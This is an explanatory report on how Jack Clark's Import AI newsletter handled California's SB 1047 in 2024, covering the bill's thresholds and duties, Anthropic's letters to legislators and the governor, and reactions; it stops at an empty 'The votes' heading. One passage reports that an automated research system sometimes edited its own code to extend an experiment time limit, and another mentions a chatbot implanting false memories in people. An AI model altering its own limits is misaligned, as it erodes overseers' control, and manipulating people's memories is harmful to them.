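# Import AI and California's SB 1047, August to September 2024

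## The newsletter, its author and the bill

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes Import AI, a weekly newsletter about AI research. SB 1047 was a California bill meant to prevent catastrophes from the largest AI models. The state legislature passed it in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Issues 382 to 387 of Import AI, from those weeks, contain no item on the bill. Clark commented on it on the social network X instead.

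### Import AI and Jack Clark

Most issues of the newsletter have the same shape. Clark picks a handful of recent papers or product releases and summarises each in a few paragraphs, with generous quotation from the researchers. A passage labelled "Why this matters" then gives Clark's own view of the implications, and a link leads to the original. In *Import AI 383* (2024), Clark describes a Japanese team that steered live jellyfish by stimulating their muscles with electricity and used a neural network to predict how the animals would swim. The lesson Clark draws is that a mature field can gain a good deal from a little AI. Issues end with a very short science fiction story, usually under the title "Tech Tales", and a note on what inspired it. (The story in issue 383 is an inventory of things a superintelligence had hoarded before its shutdown, among them 1,500 photographs of the same barn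 in Minnesota.)

On the newsletter's Substack page, Clark says its purpose is to document the frontier of AI research and analyse "its potential implications". His larger aim is to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people, because he believes that reducing differences in what people know will help keep society stable. A law on frontier models, the most capable and most expensive to train at a given time, fits that purpose, but it suits the newsletter's format less well because nearly every item starts from a paper, a dataset or a new model.

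Import AI's *About* page puts the readership at 70,000 people a week and lists Clark as Anthropic's Head of Policy. A newer biography, AI for Good's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, puts it at more than 100,000 and lists him as Head of Public Benefit. The lower number is probably closer to the audience in 2024.

Clark came to AI as a reporter, covering distributed computer systems for The Register and then neural networks for Bloomberg, and claims to have been the only journalist in the world on either beat. Clark then became policy director of OpenAI and later helped found Anthropic. In the summer of 2024, Clark was writing for tens of thousands of people who wanted to follow AI, and also helping to run a company that SB 1047 would have regulated once it trained a large enough model. Anthropic was behind many of the bill's final committee amendments, according to thezvi in *Guide to SB 1047*.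 It then sent Newsom a letter about the amended bill, which Clark shared on social media, as McKay reported in *Anthropic Signals Cautious Support for California's AI Bill*.

### Which models and which harms

The bill's full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, and its author was State Senator Scott Wiener. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August alone, so a summary from the spring or early summer describes a somewhat different bill. Earlier drafts would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, which the August amendments removed. The version that went to Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), is the enrolled text, which is the final wording after both houses had voted.

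A covered model, one subject to the bill, had to meet two conditions. Its training had to take more than 10^26 operations, counting both operations on whole numbers and FLOPs, the usual unit, which are arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. That computing also had to cost more than $100 million, by the developer's reasonable assessment, at average cloud prices at the start of training.

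The two conditions coincide when one dollar buys 10^18 operations. If computing is cheaper than that, a model can pass the operations threshold without costing enough to count. At half the price, a developer would have to use more than 2 × 10^26 operations to meet the cost condition. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a campaign page supporting the bill, said that no model at the time was large enough to count.

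A separate rule covered fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Below either threshold, responsibility stayed with the company that had trained the original. Many of the developer's duties also extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies with other modifications and copies inside other software. This mattered most to companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone can then alter a copy.

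The bill required California's Government Operations Agency (GovOps) to issue regulations updating the two operation counts by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The dollar amounts were set in the bill itself and would rise only with inflation. GovOps could therefore have lowered the 10^26 figure, but it could not have extended the bill to a newly trained model that cost less than $100 million.

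The bill tried to prevent "critical harm", which it defined narrowly. One kind was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties. Another was a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, carried out by a model or with precise instructions from one, that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The same level of damage also counted if a model caused it while acting with limited human oversight, provided the conduct would be a serious enough crime if a person committed it. The definition also covered other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity. The California Legislature did not set a number for "mass casualties".

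The definition also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer was not responsible for harm that resulted when a chatbot repeated a chemistry textbook. It also excluded harm caused by a developer's model combined with other software if the model had not materially added to the danger.

### What a developer had to do

Before training the model, the developer had to put in place protections against theft and tampering, including by sophisticated attackers with significant resources. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, halting the training and every copy of the model under its own control. The shutdown did not have to cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

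The main document was the safety and security protocol (SSP), a developer's written plan for testing a model and limiting its catastrophic risks. It had to set out a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, explain how the tests allowed for later changes, such as someone removing the safeguards, and describe the conditions for shutting the model down. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to make senior staff responsible for compliance, review the SSP every year, publish a redacted copy and show the full one to California's Attorney General on request.

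Under the bill, each developer would write its own tests rather than use tests written by the state. The standard for most of the developer's duties was "reasonable care", which left a lot of room for judgement, both for the company and for any court that later had to decide whether the company had met it.

A second set of duties applied before the developer released the model or used it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model could reasonably cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards and ensure that people could trace the model's actions back to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill prohibited both release and that kind of internal use.

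Once a model was in use, the obligations became periodic:

- From 1 January 2026, an independent auditor had to check compliance every year, and the developer had to publish a redacted version of the audit report.
- The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a yearly statement of compliance to the Attorney General. The first was due within 30 days of release.
- The developer had to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request, in each case only if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

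The bill also protected whistleblowers. A developer could not stop employees from going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for it, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Employees" included contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on those risks. The protection also covered warnings about models too small for the rest of the bill to apply. Developers had to give staff an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send monthly updates to the person who complained.

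The bill also imposed duties on operators of large computing clusters, whether or not they developed AI. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to identify the customer, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the customer's work. The rule applied to clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations take a little under twelve days.

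### Enforcement

The Attorney General could enforce the bill through civil lawsuits. The heaviest fines were for violations from 2026 onwards that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10 percent of the value of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for a later one. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. Cluster operators and auditors faced much smaller fines, up to $50,000 for a first violation. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages.

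The final bill still allowed some legal action against a developer before any harm had happened. McKay described enforcement after the August amendments as "tied to actual harm rather than potential risks", which is roughly right for the heaviest fines, though an imminent threat was also enough. But the Attorney General could ask a court for injunctive relief, an order to do something or stop doing it, over any violation.

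To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its SSP, how faithfully the company had followed it, how it compared with the SSPs of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive, but the comparison would have tied the legal standard partly to industry practice. It would have made a company easier to sue if its precautions lagged behind its competitors', but would have had little effect if the whole industry was lax.

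Under the bill, GovOps could not bring these lawsuits. It would update the thresholds, write binding rules for the audits and issue guidance on preventing critical harm. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have to approve its regulations and guidance before they took effect. The governor would appoint five members, including one from the AI industry and one from the open-source community, and the legislature's leadership would choose the other four. No member could have a financial stake in a company the board regulated.

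One provision of the bill, which had little to do with catastrophe, called for a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster to widen access to computing power. This depended on funding from a later state budget.

### Dates

The bill went from introduction to veto in a little under eight months, according to the legislative history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

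- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- 15 August: The Assembly Appropriations Committee passes the bill with significant amendments, which Wiener had proposed in response to Anthropic and others, as the AI Safety Newsletter reported.
- 21 August: Anthropic (2024) writes to Newsom about the amended bill.
- 28 August: The Assembly passes the bill.
- 29 August: The Senate, which had passed an earlier version in May, approves the final text.
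- 29 September: Newsom vetoes the bill.

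## What Import AI printed while the bill was decided

Clark published seven issues of Import AI, numbers 381 to 387, between 5 August and 14 October 2024, and none of them mentions SB 1047. The newsletter is nominally weekly, but Clark skipped four Mondays in that time, including the one before the Assembly's vote and the one after the veto. The dates below come from Clark's own website, where issue 383 was posted twice.

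| Issue | Date (2024) | The bill at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 381 | 5 August | Before the Assembly Appropriations Committee |
| 382 | 12 August | Three days before the committee's vote |
| 383 | 18 and 19 August | Out of committee, with amendments; Anthropic's letter followed on 21 August |
| 384 | 2 September | Four days after the Senate's final vote |
| 385 | 16 September | Thirteen days before the veto |
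| 386 | 7 October | Eight days after the veto |
| 387 | 14 October | Fifteen days after the veto |

The seven issues contain 35 items, not counting the short stories. Most are about new models, datasets and experiments. Two are mainly about government policy, and several others end with a remark about it.

### Policy in the seven issues

In *Import AI 381*, published ten days before the committee vote, Clark (2024) discussed "Chips for Peace", a proposal by his former colleague Cullen O'Keefe, an AI researcher. O'Keefe modelled it on Atoms for Peace, a twentieth-century framework for nuclear technology. Under the proposal, the states that lead in AI would regulate frontier models at home, share the benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and jointly stop outsiders from undercutting the arrangement. O'Keefe conceded that the scheme would probably need a large budget and would be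 much weaker without China.

Clark worried instead that a government that thinks AI can decide the fate of nations is unlikely to be content with importing "safe" products while another state controls the technology behind them. He thought the idea pointed in the right direction but would struggle for support until it satisfied states' desire for sovereignty. Clark did not draw a comparison with SB 1047, California's attempt to regulate frontier models at home.

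The next two issues were mostly about what AI systems could do. In *Import AI 382*, Clark reported tests by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which the best systems completed some of the tasks that take people about half an hour. He also described ChipExpert, a Chinese assistant for students of chip design built on Llama 3, which Facebook had released openly. Clark pointed out that the free model was substituting for computing power that export controls had denied to China. In issue 383, he covered the AI Scientist, a system that writes research papers for $10 to $15 each. He briefly noted, as "weird safety stuff", that when its experiments exceeded a time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

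*Import AI 384* (Clark, 2024), published just after the legislature had finished with the bill, came closest to the fight over regulation. Clark recommended an essay on accelerationism and explained "e/acc" (effective accelerationism), a label popular on social media among people who strongly favour AI progress and oppose regulating it. He called e/acc "more vibes-based than thought-based" and considered it a garbled borrowing from the philosopher Nick Land. In Clark's account, e/acc supporters expect a bright future with humans in charge, so they object to anything that stops people from using technology, whereas Land expects AI to replace humans. Clark discussed hostility to regulation as an ideology and did not name any law that e/acc supporters were opposing.

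In the same issue, Clark chose an argument about speed as the best argument that AI is dangerous. Researchers at Caltech had estimated that people think at about 10 bits per second, although their senses take in at least a billion. Roads suit creatures that think at that rate, and a snail crossing one is in danger. Machines that think much faster than people could put people in the snail's position. *Import AI 385* (Clark, 2024) then returned to research findings, including an experiment in which a chatbot gave people false memories of a robbery they had watched on video.

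*Import AI 386*, the first issue after the veto, includes a short item on Clark's own job (Clark, 2024). It links to a video in which he and an Anthropic colleague discuss the stranger parts of AI policy. Clark finds it hard to reconcile "normal" policy with "weird" policy. His example of normal policy is a product safety regime that protects the public and leaves room for innovation. Weird policy starts from the possibility that an AI company builds artificial general intelligence, which would transform the world's political economy and geopolitics.

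SB 1047 required yearly audits and incident reports, which are familiar from other industries. It also required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which is harder to explain to someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software. Clark's item does not discuss the bill.

Clark returned to the weird side in 2025 with an essay in *Import AI 410* called "Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult". Eschatology is the study of the end of the world, and Clark meant the word literally. Many people go into AI policy because they are convinced that badly managed AI could completely disempower humanity or kill everyone. A legislator could take the critical harms in SB 1047 seriously and still think the end of the world far-fetched.

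### Distributed training and the computing threshold

Clark's most persistent policy argument in these months was about distributed training, in which computers in many places, linked over ordinary networks, train one model. Normally, the chips training a model exchange data constantly, so they need very fast connections and have to sit close together in one data centre. In distributed training, each site works alone for a while, and the sites combine their results only occasionally.

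Issue 381 described how the start-up Prime Intellect released OpenDiLoCo, an open-source version of a Google method, and used it to train a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The 32 chips were split into four groups, one in Canada, one in Finland and two in different American states. Each group took 500 training steps between exchanges, over connections as slow as 127 megabits per second, and the company reported that its chips stayed 90 to 95 percent utilised. The resulting models were a little worse than conventionally trained ones. Clark saw a problem for "know your customer" rules, which require sellers of computing power to check who is buying a lot of it, because a customer could buy smaller amounts from several sellers and combine them.

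A month later, Clark covered DisTrO, a technique from the start-up Nous Research that cut the communication between chips by a factor of 857 in a test on a 1.2-billion-parameter model. That ratio would reduce 100 gigabits per second of traffic to about 117 megabits per second. The model scored about as well as one trained in the usual way. The evidence was a very short preliminary report, and Clark wrote that the technique "could be a big deal, or could be a nothingburger".

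The fullest version of the argument came after the veto. In *Import AI 387*, Clark reported that Prime Intellect had started training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers contributed by individuals and companies. He wrote that much of AI policy rests on the "load-bearing assumption" that governments can control the frontier by monitoring large, centralised collections of computers. If hundreds of smaller collections can do the same work together, the assumption fails. Export controls would also be less effective, because a country could pool older chips for a frontier training run, although the run would cost more than it should. Clark added that Prime Intellect had some way to go, since he estimated that frontier models had more than 500 billion parameters.

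Clark did not apply any of this to SB 1047. The link is a reader's inference, and it is stronger for some parts of the bill than for others. The 10^26 threshold counted all the computing that went into a model, wherever it took place, so splitting a run across ten sites would not have exempted the developer. But the bill's separate rules for computing clusters, which were meant to reveal who was training such models, depended on concentration because they covered only machines joined by data-centre networking of more than 100 gigabits per second.

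Suppose a developer had rented ten clusters in different cities, each with a tenth of the capacity at which those rules began to apply. Together they could in theory have trained a model as fast as one cluster at the limit, but none of the ten operators would have had to identify the customer. The developer would still have had to give the state a safety and security protocol, but California would have found it harder to learn that the developer existed. If the computers had belonged to dozens of volunteers, it might also have been unclear who the developer was.

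In 2024 this was a problem for the future. In December, *Import AI 393* (Clark, 2024) reported that INTELLECT-1 had finished training on a trillion tokens (word fragments). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 10^22 operations for INTELLECT-1. The bill's threshold was about 1,700 times higher. Clark also warned that decentralised training has drawbacks of its own.

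Still, the runs were growing quickly. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, was roughly ten times the size of what Prime Intellect had trained in the summer. By April 2025, Clark (2025) was describing INTELLECT-2, which had 32 billion parameters and, at the time of writing, 18 contributors. If that growth had continued until such runs reached the frontier, a law that relied on operators to report large customers would probably have needed revision.

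### What 10^26 operations cost

Because of the bill's $100 million condition, the price of computing mattered as much as the amount. Clark had earlier estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. (At the same rate, 10^25 operations, the figure in the European Union's AI Act, cost about $7 million.) If that was right, a model could pass the operations threshold and still be $30 million short of the cost condition. The developer would reach $100 million only at

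10^26 × (100 / 70) ≈ 1.43 × 10^26 operations.

If computing prices then halved, 10^26 operations would cost $35 million, and the developer could perform about 2.86 × 10^26 before the bill applied. Training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would cost $140 million at the old price, making it a covered model, but only $70 million at the new price, so the bill would no longer cover it.

The $70 million estimate may be too low, based on a rough check against figures Clark printed elsewhere. In issue 384 he gave the training time of the largest Llama 3 model as 30.84 million chip-hours, and in issue 393 he gave its size as 403 billion parameters and its training data as more than 15 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, training it took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, or 1.2 × 10^18 per chip-hour. At Facebook's rate, 10^26 operations would take about 85 million chip-hours. A developer could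 pay no more than 82 cents per chip-hour to keep the cost to $70 million. At $2 per chip-hour, computing would cost $170 million.

The bill's two conditions coincide at a price of about $1.18 per chip-hour. Clark's estimate is below that price and the $2 example is above it, so it is uncertain whether the cost condition would have exempted anyone at 2024 prices.

The bill's $100 million threshold probably would have exempted more models over time, partly because of a trend Clark described in issue 386. Writing about HiFloat8, a format Huawei developed for training models with 8-bit numbers, he explained that the industry had been moving from 32-bit to 16-bit and then to 8-bit arithmetic because lower precision saves time and money. SB 1047 counted operations the same way whatever their precision, so a developer who switched to 8-bit training could go further past 10^26 operations before spending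 $100 million.

In *Import AI 367*, Clark wrote that companies such as Amazon were already spending close to $100 million on single training runs and were looking ahead to runs of $1 billion. He contrasted them with Databricks, which had spent $10 million on an openly released model, and concluded that there were two frontiers, a closed one and an open one that cost perhaps a tenth as much. The bill's $100 million threshold was close to the cost of joining the closed frontier. A developer like Databricks could have spent several times as much on a new model without falling under the bill.

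### Why Clark may have left the bill out

Other newsletters followed SB 1047 closely. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) read the whole amended bill and wrote a guide to it in short and long versions. In his weekly round-up *AI #78*, he collected reactions to the amendments and told readers that the outcome would depend on Newsom. The AI policy newsletter Transformer also followed the bill. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter covered the August amendments, and a year later it called SB 53, California's next attempt, a "weaker sequel". After the veto, Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* gave the supporters' version, mostly from anonymous sources.

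Clark gave no reason in the seven issues for leaving the bill out. The best-supported explanation is that Import AI is mainly about research. None of the 35 items is about a bill or a new law anywhere. The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, four days before issue 381, and Clark did not cover that either. By contrast, Mowshowitz and the Center for AI Safety routinely write about legislation.

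The research focus does not explain everything, because Clark made exceptions for O'Keefe's proposal, an essay on accelerationism and, in *Import AI 377*, the policy objective of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. An item on SB 1047 would have fitted in with these.

Clark may also have avoided the subject because of his position at Anthropic, since any item on the bill would have raised the question of whose view it expressed. No direct evidence supports this explanation, and some of his actions count against it. He told readers of his connection to O'Keefe and discussed the proposal anyway, promoted an Anthropic video about policy in issue 386, and commented on the bill on X under his own name.

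Lack of time may have been one reason. No issue appeared on four Mondays, and in issue 387 Clark apologised for a "somewhat shorter than usual issue", saying he preferred to publish weekly rather than save up material for a longer issue. Issue 387 had three items, one of which was about Facebook's new video models.

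## Anthropic's letter to Governor Newsom and Jack Clark's comment on it

Clark commented on SB 1047 while sharing a letter that Anthropic had just sent to Newsom. A month earlier, the company had refused to support the bill as it stood and had explained what would change its mind. Wiener then rewrote much of the bill, so the August letter was partly an assessment of how much of Anthropic's advice he had taken.

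### What Anthropic asked for in July

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Hank Dempsey, the company's state and local policy lead, signed the letter. Its subject line gave Anthropic's formal position as "Support if Amended". Anthropic promised to support the bill if the legislature made every change the company proposed, and said it "may or may not" do so if the legislature made only some.

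Anthropic agreed with what it called the bill's "safety core", that frontier developers should have some plan like an SSP, be honest with the public about it, and have a reason to make it work. The company objected to pre-harm enforcement. Under the July bill, the state could seek large penalties over an inadequate SSP before any harm had happened, and a new agency would write guidance on what was adequate. Anthropic doubted that anyone knew enough to write that guidance. It cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which it described as the industry's first plan of this kind. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy, but the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities.

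The company proposed deterrence instead. Each developer would write and publish its own SSP. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if the developer had no SSP, failed to follow the one it had or lied about it, or if there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened and a poor SSP had materially contributed, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

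Anthropic defended shared liability by contrasting AI developers with laptop manufacturers. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts rightly don't hold the manufacturer liable, because it could not realistically have prevented the misuse. But a developer can in principle train an AI system to refuse to help, so it has a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps to prevent them. In making this argument, Anthropic, which sells such systems, conceded some responsibility for what its customers do.

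### What the legislature granted

Wiener announced his amendments on 15 August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes them for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill. LegiScan lists a further revision on 22 August, the day after Anthropic's second letter, so the outcomes below are based on the final text.

| Anthropic's request | Outcome | The final bill |
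|---|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing, ignored or misrepresented SSPs and imminent catastrophic risk | Partly granted | The heaviest fines require harm or an imminent threat; injunctions do not |
| Consider the quality of the SSP when judging reasonable care | Granted | It is one of four factors for the court |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Granted | The division is gone, but GovOps has three of its main duties |
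| Drop uniform pricing for computing and AI models | Granted | No pricing rules |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Refused | The checks remain |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements about an SSP and failures to follow it | Refused | Protection covers warnings about any model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Expect less precise and reproducible test plans | Partly granted | Developers record replicable tests before release, not before training |
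| Make clear that outsiders can test a model before the developer has finished its own tests | Granted | Reasonable evaluation does not trigger the pre-release duties |
| Remove criminal penalties | Granted | No penalty of perjury |
| Exclude authorised military and intelligence operations from "critical harm", and drop the catch-all category | Partly granted | An exemption covers conflicts with federal contracts; the catch-all remains |
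| Have developers publish a redacted SSP instead of filing it with the division | Granted | Developers publish it and send a copy to the Attorney General |
| Remove whistleblower duties for contractors | Partly granted | Contractors can rely on the developer's complaints channel |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly granted | $10 million, with no percentage |
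| Replace deletion of a model's weights with secure storage | Partly granted | The bill names neither as a remedy |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Refused | 72 hours |

LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024) reproduces the version of 3 July, which Anthropic was responding to. It allowed fines for any violation from 2026 onwards, but courts could issue injunctions only over a model that had already done harm or posed an imminent threat. Oddly, the final bill applied the harm condition to the heaviest fines and removed it from injunctions. Anthropic had escaped most of the fines it feared, but the wording on injunctions was now looser than in the version it had complained about.

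Calvin presented the new wording as a simplification. He argued that California courts already grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the Attorney General would still have to meet a high standard. If he was right, removing the condition mattered less than the text suggests. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. That was an overstatement, since injunctions and some fines were still possible.

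The bill only partly adopted Anthropic's request on fine-tuning, and the two rules could still differ widely. Both set the cost threshold at $10 million for a model that cost $100 million. For a model that cost $1 billion, Anthropic's threshold would have been $100 million. A company that spent $50 million fine-tuning that model would have been exempt under Anthropic's rule, but not under the bill if the fine-tuning also passed the threshold for operations.

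The final bill made the July version's auditing requirements stricter. It moved the first compulsory audits from 2028 to 2026 and required GovOps to write binding rules for them, whereas the July version's guidance for auditors was voluntary.

According to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, Wiener conceded that the amendments did not include everything Anthropic had asked for, but he believed they addressed the company's core concerns. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog complained that the amendments loosened legal liability but thought the bill's framework had survived. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still found substantial problems in the bill's basic design.

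### The letter of 21 August

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" (Anthropic, 2024). He thought it had improved enough that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. He also thought that companies like Anthropic could feasibly comply and that the bill would largely exempt smaller companies.

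Amodei saw three main benefits. First, companies would have to publish SSPs and tell the truth about them. Several leading developers already had such plans, but others had none or were vague about theirs, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its plan or test results. He considered this a major improvement with "very little downside", since each company would still choose the details of its own SSP.

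The second benefit was that the bill tied liability to the quality of the SSP. It clarified that a developer might share responsibility for foreseeable harm that others did with its model, and that a careful SSP would help its defence. This was close to what Anthropic had proposed in July, but Anthropic had wanted courts to weigh the SSP after a catastrophe, while the final bill made it relevant whenever a court decided whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

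The third benefit Amodei named was an incentive for safety research. He agreed with a point opponents of regulation often make, that nobody yet knows the best way to make advanced AI safe. He took this as a reason not to write detailed rules too early, but also as a reason to push companies to find out, because otherwise they might put all their effort into making models more powerful. A developer that expects a court to examine its SSP has a reason to work out which risks are real and how to reduce them.

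Amodei's first remaining concern was how GovOps and the auditors would work together. Under the California Legislature's final text, developers had to consider GovOps's guidance but did not have to follow it, whereas GovOps's audit rules were binding. The auditor would check every duty, including reasonable care, and a redacted report would go to the Attorney General, who could seek an injunction. If auditors treated the guidance as the measure of reasonable care, companies would have felt much the same pressure to follow it as if it were binding. Amodei did not expect this to happen, but he found the language ambiguous enough to worry about.

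He was also troubled by the power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred, which he called "a vector for overreach". He listed customer checks by cloud providers, short deadlines for reporting incidents and broad whistleblower protections as problems the amendments had not addressed. He wrote that the resulting burdens would probably be manageable if the state applied the law judiciously and did not use it for unrelated purposes.

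The rest of the letter was about AI regulation in general. Anthropic's work with specialists in biological and computer security pointed to serious misuse "in the coming years – perhaps in as little as 1-3 years" (August 2025 to August 2027). Amodei thought that national security risks might in theory belong with the federal government, but he doubted that Congress would act in time. He also thought that detailed rules, like those for aircraft and cars, might make sense in perhaps two to three years, once the industry had established best practices, so by his estimates serious misuse could begin before then.

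His answer was adaptable regulation, which could require a company to have a safety process without dictating its contents. He considered three things essential in any such law:

- **Transparency.** The public and lawmakers need a way to check whether companies follow their safety plans and what their tests find.
- **Incentives.** Disclosure alone would let a company publish a weak plan and face only public disapproval. Liability, insurance rules or private regulators could give it a stronger reason to prevent catastrophes.
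- **Little collateral damage.** Burdensome or illogical rules could discredit the whole effort to prevent catastrophic risks. Amodei partly blamed the opposition to SB 1047 on its supporters, who had "underrated this issue until very late in the process".

### Why the letter was not an endorsement

A company can predict that a bill's benefits "likely" outweigh its costs without formally supporting it, which would publicly commit the company to the whole bill, including the parts it dislikes. In July, Anthropic had promised support only if it got every change it asked for. It did not get them all, so it was free to withhold support. The subject line of its August letter gives the bill's number and Wiener's name but no position. Amodei offered to inform Newsom's decision and did not ask him to sign.

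When Clark shared the letter on X, he wrote that it "isn't an endorsement", a line McKay also quoted, but an assessment of the bill's advantages and drawbacks. He added that SB 1047 personally struck him as typical of the problems society meets when it thinks about safety in a fast-moving industry. He asked how people should balance precaution against an experimental approach, how safety can become part of how frontier companies work without stifling them, and what third parties, from government bodies to auditors, should do. Clark thought the bill had been so divisive partly because it tried to deal with these questions, which have "few obvious answers".

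Amodei's letter gave at least tentative answers to all three, including flexible SSPs, liability and outside audits. Clark's comment did not contradict them, but it focused more on the difficulty of the problem than on the merits of the bill. He did not say in the post whether he personally hoped Newsom would sign it.

Some of the press paid little attention to the distinction. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) opened by reporting that the company had "announced its support", though it also quoted Amodei's doubts. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 a year later, it used the word "endorsing" and criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's effort. Amodei had been milder in his letter to Newsom, praising the flexibility of the SSPs and mostly limiting his worries about rigid rules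 to the audits.

### Reactions to the letter

Supporters of the bill were delighted with the letter. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote that Anthropic had explained the bill's "importance, urgency, and feasibility". The journalist Garrison Lovely thought the letter might decide whether the bill survived, because a leading developer had contradicted predictions of disaster. Amodei was well placed to judge the compliance burden, since his own company would have borne it. He called it "likely" feasible and said this depended partly on how the state applied the law.

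Mowshowitz also welcomed the letter, but disputed the word "halfway". He counted three of Anthropic's six major requests as met, two as mostly met and one, on customer checks, as refused. He counted five of the nine minor requests as met, three as partly met and one as refused. Weighting them all by importance, he concluded that the company had got at least 75 percent of what it wanted.

That looks somewhat generous. On a stricter reading of the final text, the legislature granted six requests, partly granted six and refused three. If a partial grant counts as half, Anthropic got nine out of 15, or 60 percent. The clearest disagreement is over whistleblowers. Mowshowitz did not count that request as refused, but the final bill still protected warnings unrelated to an SSP, and Amodei listed the issue as unaddressed. Any such score depends on how much weight each request gets. Ending most pre-harm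 fines mattered far more to Anthropic than the reporting deadline, and someone who weights that change heavily could reasonably get to 75 percent.

Mowshowitz's more serious criticism was that Anthropic seemed terrified of "absolutely any form of pre-harm enforcement". He argued that if AI might soon threaten everyone, the state cannot let a company behave irresponsibly and rely on the threat of punishment after something has gone horribly wrong. The charge is not literally true, because in July Anthropic had accepted legal action before any harm occurred if a company lied about its SSP or failed to follow it, or if there was an imminent catastrophic risk.

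But the proposal did leave the gap that worried him. A company could have written a weak SSP, published it and followed it faithfully, and the state could not have acted until the danger was imminent. Anthropic was counting on the fear of liability to prevent this, but liability is a weaker deterrent for a company that does not believe in the risk or could never pay for the damage. Anthropic had presented sceptics' freedom to ignore the risks "at their own peril" as an advantage of its plan, although a mass-casualty event would mostly harm other people.

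He also saw a tension between Anthropic's call for "very adaptable" regulation and its nervousness about how officials might adapt the rules. Amodei could reply that he wanted companies to be able to revise their own methods, not officials to have wide discretion. This reply works for the SSPs but is weaker for audits, because Amodei named third-party auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable and then put auditing first among his concerns about the bill.

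Some opponents of the bill were much angrier. One post on X, with more than 600,000 views, called for a boycott of Anthropic and treated the bill as a plot by the company. Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, was among those warning that Anthropic's customers would notice its attitude to progress. Brian Chau, who also opposed the bill, was uncomfortable with the hostility.

The letters are poor evidence for a plot. In July Anthropic had declined to support the bill and asked the legislature to remove the proposed regulator from it, and the bill would have applied to Anthropic's largest models. It is more reasonable to suspect that the bill would have given Anthropic a competitive advantage, because it already had a safety plan much like the one the bill required and would have spent less on compliance than a rival starting from nothing. But by Anthropic's account Google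 and OpenAI had similar frameworks, so any advantage over its largest competitors would have been small.

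## The legislature's vote, the opposing campaigns and the veto

A week after Anthropic's letter, the Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16. The Senate approved the final text the next day by 30 to 9, and Newsom had until the end of September to decide. By then OpenAI, several business groups and some of California's best-known Democrats in Congress had publicly opposed the bill.

### The votes

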